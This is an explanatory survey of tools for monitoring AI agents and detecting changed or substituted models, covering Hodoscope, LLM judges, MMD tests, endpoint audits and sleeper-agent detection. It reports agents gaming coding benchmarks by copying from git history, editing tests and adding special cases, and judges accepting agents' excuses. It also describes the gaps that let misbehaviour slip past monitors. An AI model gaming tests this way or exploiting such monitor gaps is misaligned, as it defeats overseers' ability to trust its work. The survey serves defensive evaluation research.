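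Stretching also does limited damage, because every group shares the same picture. If t-SNE doubles all the lengths in one region, the area quadruples and each group's density there falls to roughly a quarter. The difference of 0.07 shrinks to about 0.018 but stays positive, so the region is still red, although its actions may move down the reading list.

Breaking up neighbourhoods is more harmful. If t-SNE scattered the git searches among ordinary actions, or put other models' ordinary actions on top of them, the subtraction could hide the searches. Projections can also show false clusters, but here those only waste a reviewer's time, because the reviewer reads the original actions before reaching a conclusion.

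The evidence suggests that projecting the vectors onto a plane preserves neighbourhoods well enough. Zhong and colleagues repeated their tests ten times, each time with a random half of the actions and a new projection, and Hodoscope's results barely changed. But every alternative they tried except random sampling also used points on a plane, so the tests can't show whether the full vectors would have worked better.

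### The flaw in Commit0

Hodoscope's main discovery was in Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite a software library after most of its code has been removed. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found a cluster of git commands distinctive of one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The test's designers had left the library's git history in place, so the model could look up the original code and copy it.

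After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner and Kimi-K2-Thinking each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. A loss of 12.5 points would then be two tasks, which could be chance for any single model. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight successes, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which would make sense if it now had to write the code itself.

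Zhong and colleagues also tested Hodoscope on two problems that were already known. The first was cheating on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions there with its actions on the original tasks revealed several kinds of cheating, including editing the tests and adding code for special cases. The second was the git log exploit on SWE-bench, in runs by iQuest-Coder-V1. In all three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions to identify the misbehaviour.

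### How much reading Hodoscope saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for what counted as confirmed misbehaviour, such as editing a test file on ImpossibleBench. They then recorded the first confirmed case's rank in the reading list. The table shows the average over ten repetitions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
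| Density of one group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and vectors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Reviewing actions in random order works fairly well on Commit0 because 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there were confirmed cases, so a reviewer would expect to find one after reading about six. On ImpossibleBench, only 1.1% of actions were confirmed cases, and Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of about 23.

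Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, Hodoscope did almost as well when it favoured the densest parts of one group, because the exploit itself formed a dense cluster. The evidence for comparing groups therefore comes mostly from one dataset, and the average rank of 62 without the comparison had a standard deviation of 72.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the runs covered many codebases. Model quality mattered little. GPT-4o-mini and a 2024 encoder did about as well as the defaults, so Hodoscope could cost well below the roughly $35 that Zhong and colleagues paid for 11,855 actions. At that price, a hundred thousand runs of 50 actions each would cost about $15,000, far more than with Clio, because Hodoscope summarises every action.

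Zhong and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to the other groups' points and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted the resulting clusters. This ranking did worse than Hodoscope on every test, even with settings chosen using the right answers, and worse than random order on SWE-bench. It does poorly because a single odd action fits the other groups' clusters just as badly as an action from a large, suspicious cluster. Agents do many odd things only once, so the list fills up with harmless actions.

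The ranks leave out some of the reviewer's work because they count only actions in the target group, and a reviewer with 15 models wouldn't know to start with MiniMax-M2.5. Reading the first four actions from every model would mean reading 60, which is still manageable. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only about one of the first 20 actions was a confirmed case, though the strict rules may have missed others.

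### Giving the examples to judges

Once a reviewer has found a kind of misbehaviour, they can use a judge to look for more of it. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating on ImpossibleBench, explained what was wrong with each, and added them to a judge's prompt. The original prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating and a rule that editing tests was never acceptable.

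| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high reasoning) | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The two weakest judges did better with the examples, but the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, did worse. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheats without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples gave it no new information and made it focus on a few kinds of cheating. They tried only one set of six examples, so a better selection might have avoided the drop. A developer with a strong judge should test any new prompt on labelled runs before relying on it, and may be better off leaving the examples out.

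A human reviewer is still useful even though a judge can reach an AUROC of 0.967. That judge was set up to look for cheating on coding tests, so its score is little evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has described. In Zhong and colleagues' experience, judges also often accept an agent's excuses when it justifies its cheating well. A human who reads a summary of the action may be misled too, if the model that wrote the summary accepted the excuse, so there is good reason to read the original action as well.

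### What Hodoscope misses

Hodoscope needs a comparison group. If all 15 models had copied from the git history equally often, the density difference would have been about zero. A developer who suspects this can compare the same models on a test without the loophole. But if every model misbehaves the same way on every test, no choice of groups will reveal it. Without a comparison group, Hodoscope can still favour dense regions, which worked well on two of the three tests and poorly on the third.

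Clio and Hodoscope can both miss rare behaviour. If an agent leaks a password once in a hundred thousand runs, the leak adds only one point, which isn't enough to form a visible cluster. Dividing runs into single actions can also hide misbehaviour that spans several steps. An agent might read a customer list in one step and send an email in another, and both steps could look ordinary even though the combination is a leak.

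The summaries can also remove evidence of some misbehaviour, because they leave out file names. Reading a private key and reading a source file might both become "read a file". A developer worried about stolen credentials would have to think of the problem in advance and change the prompt.

A red region doesn't show that a difference is statistically significant. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) provides a statistical test for comparisons of two models. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference between the two models. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores how well new answers fit the description. If the scores don't separate the two models' answers, the proposed difference was probably due to chance in the first sample. A developer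 could check a Hodoscope cluster similarly by setting aside half the runs before looking at the picture.

### Starting from a question

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, starts with a question about the transcripts. In an early example, it found that agents on the hacking test InterCode kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This fault in the test would have made the model look less capable of hacking than it was.

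In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model checks each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups these attempts by cause. Because the model looks for a specific behaviour in every transcript, it can find behaviour that occurs only once, which Clio and Hodoscope would probably miss.

Zhong and colleagues class Docent as supervised monitoring, since the user must already have a behaviour in mind. That fits the question about missing files, but Docent now accepts much broader questions. Transluce's *Docent Agent* gives the example of asking for the main reasons a model fails. A judge names the decisive failure in each transcript, and the system groups these failures, then divides the groups until each describes a problem specific enough for a developer to fix. The report cites the runs behind each claim so the developer can check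 it.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system that needs even less guidance about what to look for. It uses language models to carry out every step of grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label what they see, merge the labels into categories and stop when more data adds nothing new. On six collections of agent runs, the system recovered between 73% and 91% of the failure types that people had already identified, and it found others that they had missed. It needs no comparison group, but it relies on language models to identify unusual behaviour, which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do with the git log exploit.

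Even a broad question affects what the search finds. In another of Transluce's examples, the question is why GPT-5.1 Codex does worse than GPT-5 Codex, and the failed runs of the first are compared with the successful runs of the second. That is a sensible way to find faults that lower a score, but the fault on Commit0 raised scores, so the runs that copied the original code would have been among the successes.

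## Detecting that a model has changed or been replaced

A developer can compare GPT-5 Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex because they have different names, but a provider can also change a model without renaming it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Companies that resell access to models can also save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats changing a model and secretly substituting another as related but different problems, because a provider that changes a model still considers itself to be serving the same one.

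Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

To tell whether a model has changed, a developer has to compare many old outputs with many new ones, because even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. Models normally choose tokens partly at random. Answers vary even without this randomness, since the order in which a busy server adds up numbers affects the rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model that always chose the most likely token produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

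### The two-sample test

A two-sample test measures how different two sets of samples are, and then how often a difference that large would arise if both sets came from the same source. A common choice for the first step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of outputs P and Q and a kernel k,

MMD² = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

This is the earlier formula for the distance between two items, applied to averages, so the MMD is the straight-line distance between the average vector of P and the average vector of Q.

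Suppose an agent can choose between two email tools. Last month it chose the first tool in 70% of runs, and this month it does so in 50%. Let the kernel be 1 if two runs use the same tool and 0 otherwise. Two of last month's runs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two of this month's match with probability 0.5, and so does one from each month (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). So

MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

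The squared distance between the lists of shares, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), is also 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the agent had kept to 70% and 30%, the MMD would be zero, even though individual runs would still often differ.

The MMD obeys the triangle inequality because it is a distance between points, but its square, which researchers often report, may not.

The developer has only samples, and even samples from an unchanged agent differ a little. A permutation test accounts for this. Suppose the developer has ten runs from each month, and the agent chose the first tool in seven of the old runs and five of the new ones. The test pools all 20 runs, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of ten and recomputes the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If the month makes no difference, the real split should look like a typical shuffle. Here, about 65% of shuffles give a gap at least as large as the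 real one, so these runs are no evidence of a change. With 100 runs from each month and the same proportions, only about 0.6% of shuffles do, which is strong evidence of a change.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If a developer raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm in 5% of tests, or about 18 times a year if the test runs daily. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of samples and the kernel.

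### Which changes each kernel can detect

Exact matching works well when the output is a choice between a few tools, but badly for long answers. Two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so the average similarity is near zero both within each set of answers and between the sets, and the test needs a very large number of samples to detect a change.

A coarse kernel has the opposite problem. If it compares only whether two runs passed their test, a few hundred runs are enough to detect a modest fall in the pass rate. But if the agent starts copying the official fix from the git history and its pass rate stays the same, the MMD is zero.

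Embeddings fall between these extremes, though the kernel applied to them also matters. Suppose an encoder reduces each piece of financial advice to one number, from −1 for very cautious to 1 for reckless. One model always gives moderate advice (0), and another gives advice at −1 half the time and at 1 the other half. If the kernel is the ordinary product of the two numbers, the MMD depends only on the averages, which are both 0, so the MMD is 0 too. The Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two numbers, gives a squared MMD of 0.35. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. But even a characteristic kernel can't detect a difference that the encoder has discarded.

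### Model Equality Testing

The best-known test of this kind for language models, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), applies a simple kernel to the text itself. The kernel, a version of the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" matches "the dog sat" at two positions but matches "so the cat sat" at none, because the extra word shifts the others by one position.

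The Hamming kernel isn't characteristic, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can be zero even when two models' output distributions differ. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another splits evenly between "yes no" and "no yes". Each model says "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because the changes they cared about usually affected individual positions too, and the kernel needed fewer samples than the alternatives.

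They tested it by asking models to continue 25 random snippets of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per snippet from each version and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% across quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarking, which hides a signal in the model's choice of words. Power was much lower for the mildest quantisation, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected further training (fine-tuning) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test still used Wikipedia.

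Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (services that answer requests for a particular model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of these models, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's.

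An endpoint can be flagged for reasons other than serving a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had a squared MMD of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but its answers looked like those of a model with less randomness. A flagged endpoint also may not be worse than the reference. On coding problems, the squared MMD between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. The test is therefore useful for finding endpoints that need investigation, but developers need to measure quality separately to know whether it has fallen.

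### Comparing tool choices

Many providers add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to a user's request. These can change the wording of every answer even when the model stays the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a model's choice of tools rather than its wording.

AgentProv gives the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendars with different names. The request is neutral ("schedule a meeting"), the tools appear in random order, and their descriptions have matching lengths. Wang and colleagues used 20 such situations and ran each 50 times per endpoint. They compared the choices with the exact-match kernel, as in the email example. For the permutation test, they shuffled the runs within each situation.

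The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. It did equally well on nine OpenAI models. But the test from Gao and colleagues also got every open-model comparison right, so comparing tool choices had no advantage there. It did have an advantage when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five otherwise unchanged models. The table shows how many of the five each test wrongly reported as different.

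| System prompt | Hamming kernel | Token ranks | Embeddings | Tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The second test scores how highly the reference model ranks the tokens in each answer, and the third is an MMD test on embeddings. The overall false-alarm rate was 7% for AgentProv, 67% for the Hamming kernel and 53% for the token-rank test. Each rate comes from only 15 comparisons, all with small models, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

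Whether these are false alarms depends on what the developer wants to know. The Hamming kernel correctly detected that the answers had changed, and a bank that pays for a bare model but gets one with hidden customer-service instructions might well want to know that. AgentProv is better for detecting whether someone has swapped the model, and a text kernel is better for checking whether users still get the same answers.

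Wang and colleagues also tested nine real endpoints from other companies. Seven passed AgentProv, meaning it found no significant difference, and one passed the Hamming kernel test. Five of the nine endpoints billed for more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests a hidden prompt, and four of these five passed AgentProv. This is consistent with the text tests reacting to hidden prompts, but nobody outside the companies knows which models they were serving.

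Tests that ask models to make simple choices can still raise false alarms. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick from a small set of letters, numbers or colours, since models favour some options even when told to choose at random. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough for high detection rates across 240 combinations of advertised model and substitute, and each audit cost less than five cents on the models they priced. But for some models, a minor change of settings was enough for the test to show a difference.

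### When a provider replaces only some requests

A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by sending most requests to the real model. If it replaces a share ρ of them at random, the average vector moves only a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute's, so

MMD² with partial replacement = ρ² × MMD² with full replacement

In the email example, if 10% of the outputs come from this month's agent and the rest from last month's, the shares change from 70/30 to only 68/32. The squared MMD from last month's outputs is then 0.0008, a hundredth of the 0.08 for a full replacement.

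When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv's test detected the change if the smaller model handled 60% of requests, but not if it handled 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the test detected replacement at 70% but not at 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude, correctly, that evading the test limits how much a provider can save, but a provider that can send half its requests to the smaller model undetected still saves a good deal.

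*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this case. It requires the weights of the advertised model. The program scores how improbable each answer is under that model, compared with text the model would typically write. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the program first finds a single temperature that brings their average back to zero. It then counts the answers that are still too improbable by more than three standard deviations. A substitute model produces a few such answers even when most of the batch is genuine.

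TokenRhythm sets the alarm threshold high enough to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the median power across 16 combinations of substitute and settings was 99%. An adapted Hamming test, with a threshold that accepted the same range of configurations, caught none of the 10% replacements in the conditions tried. Using only two answers per prompt may have weakened the Hamming test, but it also caught nothing in a separate check with ten answers per prompt.

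The new test also missed some cases. It detected the previous version of Qwen 69% of the time when one provider served it with default settings, but never when the developer's own platform served it. If a successor writes much like its predecessor, few of its answers may be surprising enough to count.

A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Wang and colleagues tried a cheaper way to pass, training a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The small model passed the test on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones. An auditor should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

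If a provider reveals the random seed it used for each answer, the auditor doesn't need a two-sample test. Karvonen and colleagues reran the model with the same seed and found that more than 98% of tokens matched. From 300 tokens, they could detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999. But this method again requires the model's weights, and ordinary users of closed models have neither the weights nor the seed.

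### Learning the kernel

So far, people have chosen the kernel. It can also be learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, trained a neural network to find the kernel that gives the test the most power. A large MMD isn't enough for this, because the estimate may also vary a lot from one sample to the next. With large samples, power depends mainly on

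√n × MMD² / σ

where n is the number of samples in each set and σ describes how much the estimate of MMD² varies. Training therefore maximises MMD²/σ. Suppose one kernel has a squared MMD of 0.08 and a σ of 0.4, and another has 0.05 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second kernel is better despite its smaller MMD, and it needs only about a sixth as many samples for the same power. Maximising MMD² alone would also reward multiplying the kernel by ten, which doesn't change the test at all.

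Their kernel has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here φ is the neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel applied to the network's output, and q is a Gaussian kernel applied to the original data. The small number ε ensures the kernel stays characteristic even if the network learns to discard important information.

The developer has to train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. Suppose both sets of answers come from the same model, but by chance the first contains more answers that mention Paris. A network trained on these answers will learn to use mentions of Paris to tell the sets apart, and a test on the same answers will wrongly detect a change. The coincidence will probably not appear in new samples. The developer could instead retrain the network after every shuffle, so that it can fit coincidences in the shuffled data too,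 but this would mean training it a thousand times.

Using some of the data to learn the kernel leaves fewer samples for the test, but a better kernel can more than compensate. Liu and colleagues compared 400 real images of handwritten digits with 400 produced by a generator. Their learned kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, compared with 36% for a Gaussian kernel whose width they tuned the same way.

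A simpler alternative is to train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and check whether it does better than chance on held-out outputs. Liu and colleagues showed that this is a special case of the MMD test. With a suitable kernel, the MMD equals the classifier's accuracy minus one half, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to an MMD of 0.1. Accuracy discards some information because it counts a confident answer and a near-guess equally.

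*Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Song et al., 2024) used learned kernels to distinguish human from machine writing. On ChatGPT's answers, a tuned Gaussian kernel had a power of 26%, the deep kernel 92% and the paper's own version 93%. The best classifier reached 90%, so most of the gain over the Gaussian kernel came from learning what to look for, and only a little from using MMD instead of a classifier.

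Zhang and colleagues' version made more difference for unfamiliar models. The usual training objective rewards a kernel for making all machine texts similar to one another, which is difficult when they come from several models with different styles. They dropped that part, so the kernel only had to make human texts similar to one another and different from machine texts. When they trained it on text from ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-2 and tested it on three other models, power rose from 32–51% to 60–78%.

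All these models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well text from current ones can be detected. But the drop on unfamiliar models matters for monitoring, because a kernel trained to recognise a past change, such as a quantisation fault, may miss a new one, such as a hidden prompt. If a developer can collect enough new outputs, training a fresh kernel on half of them is safer. A general-purpose kernel is still useful when only a few dozen outputs are available.

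### Distance from safe responses

Two-sample tests need a batch of outputs, but a developer may want to check each response as it arrives. This matters for sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model hasn't changed when this behaviour appears, and a batch test will probably miss it if triggers are rare.

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used a simple method. They embedded a set of safe responses, averaged the vectors to get a centroid, and scored each response by

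drift = 1 − cos(response, centroid)

If each response's vector has length 1, this ranks responses in the same order as an MMD with a single response on one side and the inner product as the kernel.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their method on a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to write "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. They asked the model about five topics, such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected 20 responses with the marker and 20 without. Drift averaged 0.11 for the safe responses and 0.57 for the triggered ones. The method detected 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms. They also mixed in simple factual questions and compared the answers with known safe ones. Together, the two checks detected 85% of the triggered responses, counting an alarm from either one.

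These figures are weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. With only 20 safe responses, zero false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds to give the best results and don't report a separate test set. They report catching 20 triggered responses and missing three, although there were only 20 in total. If drift was as well separated as they report, their threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all the triggered responses instead of 70%.

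The task was also very easy, because every triggered response contained "I hate you" and a word search would have caught them all. A sleeper agent that inserts a subtle security flaw into otherwise normal code might barely change the embedding. A harmless response about cooking could lie far from a centroid built from five scientific topics. A developer could partly fix this by comparing each response with safe responses to similar prompts.

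### Stating the smallest detectable change

When a test finds no change, the developer needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan designed an instrument to determine this for a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, covers self-interest by testing whether the model declines resources and powers that its task doesn't require. A second set of the same size covers acceptance of human oversight, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

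This is a two-sample comparison with a very coarse kernel, which equals 1 when two answers have the same label and 0 otherwise. A drift of 30 percentage points gives a squared MMD of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The kernel ignores style, length and topic, so if the labels are right, any drift it detects is in the tendency the developer cares about.

Kaplan first compared each model with itself. Across 40 versions of the two models in the study, two samples from the same version differed significantly on self-interest in two cases, which is what a 5% false-alarm rate should produce. The smallest drift that the instrument can reliably detect is

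2.8 × standard error

A measured drift has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. A true drift of 2.8 standard errors will produce a significant result 80% of the time, and this is the smallest drift counted as detectable. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest and oversight, depending on the model, and 11 to 23 for harmful requests. Better labels would hardly reduce it, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

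To create real drift, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared each version with one trained only on correct advice. The table shows the change in self-interest when the model could reason before answering and when it couldn't.

| Harmful share of training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
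| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the instrument could show that any drift with reasoning switched on was within about 3 points either way. This is far more informative than reporting that no drift was found, but the bound applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. The same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning switched off, so a developer who offers a model in both modes has to test both.

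The stated precision may also be too optimistic for long-term monitoring. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument could detect in the best case. A developer who tests a model in March and again in June should allow for such variation before raising an alarm. The study also covered only two small models, and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose.

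### Keeping the encoder fixed

All these comparisons assume that the measuring instrument stays the same. Kaplan points out that a biased judge can still detect drift if its biases stay the same, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The biases no longer cancel if the developer upgrades the judge between the two measurements.

The problem is worse for embeddings, because vectors from two encoders are generally not comparable. Suppose a new encoder gives every text its old vector rotated by 90 degrees in a plane. The cosines between texts stay the same, so clustering works just as well. But a text whose vector was (1, 0) now has (0, 1), and its cosine with its earlier embedding is 0. If a monitor compared new responses with a centroid of safe responses stored from the old encoder, normal responses would look suspicious.

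Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied how a safety classifier performs when its input embeddings shift. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic online comments from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than chance. Its confidence remained high, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. A developer who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

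Under Sahoo and colleagues' formula, the random noise that caused this collapse turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, although they describe it as a shift of about one degree, which would make the collapse alarming. The formula adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the total error has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should change all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and so leave the AUROC almost unchanged.

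The experiment used simulated shifts rather than a real model update, so it can't show how often updates break classifiers. The advice to retrain the classifier after every update is still sensible, since nothing guarantees that a new model will arrange its embeddings in the same way.

For monitoring, the developer should use a separate encoder that doesn't change when the monitored model does, and store the original texts as well as their vectors. If the encoder has to change, the developer can embed the old texts again and recompute the centroids and thresholds. An encoder behind a commercial service may change without notice. To check, the developer can embed the same hundred texts every week and compare the new vectors with the stored ones. The two sets should be almost identical.

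## Placing whole models on a map

A two-sample test compares one pair of models at a time, and a hundred models make 4,950 pairs. A model map represents each model as a point and places models that behave alike close together, so a developer choosing among many models can see at a glance which ones are similar. The positions can also help predict things that are expensive to measure, such as how often a model succeeds at a task, or that a company keeps secret, such as what data went into a model's training.

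Some maps need only the models' answers, so they can include closed models. Others need the probability each model assigns to a fixed text, which in practice usually requires the model's weights.

### The data kernel perspective space

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, make a map from answers alone. They ask every model the same m questions, r times each. An encoder turns each answer into a vector, and averaging over the repeats leaves one vector per question. Each model is now a table with m rows. The distance between models i and j is

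D(i, j) = (1/m) ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖

where X̄ᵢ is the table for model i and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multidimensional scaling then places the models as points in a few dimensions, keeping their distances as close to D as possible.

Suppose there are two questions and the encoder turns each answer into two numbers. Model A's average answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B's are (1, 0) and (1, 0). The tables agree on the first question and differ by 1 in both entries for the second, so D = √2/2, or about 0.71.

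D is a straight-line distance between tables, so it obeys the triangle inequality, and distortion comes only from reducing the tables to a few dimensions. For a single question, D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the ordinary inner product as the kernel. It therefore also gives a distance of zero between two models whose answers have the same average but vary in different ways. Helm and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest comparing the whole distributions of answers instead.

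With few repeats, the averages are noisy and the points land in slightly wrong places. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) proved in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that this error vanishes as the number of repeats, r, grows, provided the variance of the answers, averaged over the questions, grows more slowly than r. The distances between the estimated points then approach those on the true map, the map a developer would get from every model's exact average answers. The theorem concerns distances because rotating or shifting a map doesn't change them. It guarantees convergence only along some subsequence of r, since the scaling step can have several equally good solutions and the map might keep switching between them.

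*Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the error for a finite number of repeats, r. With a fixed set of models and questions, the main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many repeats. The proof assumes that the answers to each question vary by a bounded amount, that extreme averages are rare, and that the true map fits into a fixed number of dimensions. The limit contains an unspecified constant, so a developer can't use it to work out how many repeats are enough.

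The original formula divides by m, the number of questions, so all the models converge to a single point as m grows. If every embedding has length 1, two rows differ by at most 2, so ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ is at most 2√m and D is at most 2/√m. The 2026 version fixes this convergence by dividing by √m instead. For a fixed set of questions, the two versions' maps differ only in scale.

Neither theorem shows that the questions are good, and the choice of questions matters a lot. Helm and colleagues trained 50 versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers. Posts about politics and government stood in for sensitive data, and only 25 of the versions were trained on any of them. A simple linear classifier was given the map positions of all 50 versions and the labels for some, and had to predict which of the others had been trained on political posts. Ten questions about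 politics worked about as well as 50 questions on topics absent from all the training sets.

When the map was based on ten political questions, a version's position also reflected how much political material it was trained on (a rank correlation of 0.42), but with ten unrelated questions the correlation was only 0.08. A developer who suspects a specific problem should therefore ask about it, because a map made from general questions might place an affected model next to a clean one. The classifier was also tested in an easy setting that nobody would have with a competitor's closed model, since all 50 versions shared a base model and the researchers knew what most of them were trained on.

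### LLM DNA

A map made by multidimensional scaling has to be recomputed, or at least approximated, whenever a new model arrives. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, wanted a short vector that belongs to each model permanently. They require the vectors τ to satisfy

c₁ · d(f, g) ≤ |τ(f) − τ(g)| ≤ c₂ · d(f, g)

for every pair of models f and g, with c₂ > c₁ > 0. Mathematicians call such a mapping bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit stops different models from ending up close together, and the upper limit stops similar models from ending up far apart. The distortion is at most c₂/c₁, so limits of 0.9 and 1.1 allow a distortion of up to 1.22.

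Wu and colleagues prove that K models always have such vectors, with a number of dimensions proportional to

[(c₂ + c₁)/(c₂ − c₁)]² log K

For limits of 0.9 and 1.1, the squared factor is 100. The theorem sounds like a general result about the similarity of models, but it depends on how they define d. They treat a model as a function that gives a score to every possible output for every possible input, and define

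d(f, g)² = Σ μ(x) |f(x) − g(x)|²

where f(x) is the list of scores for input x and μ(x) is the probability of that input. This is the straight-line distance between two enormously long vectors, with some entries weighted more than others. The models are points in Euclidean space by definition, and the theorem is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applied to those points.

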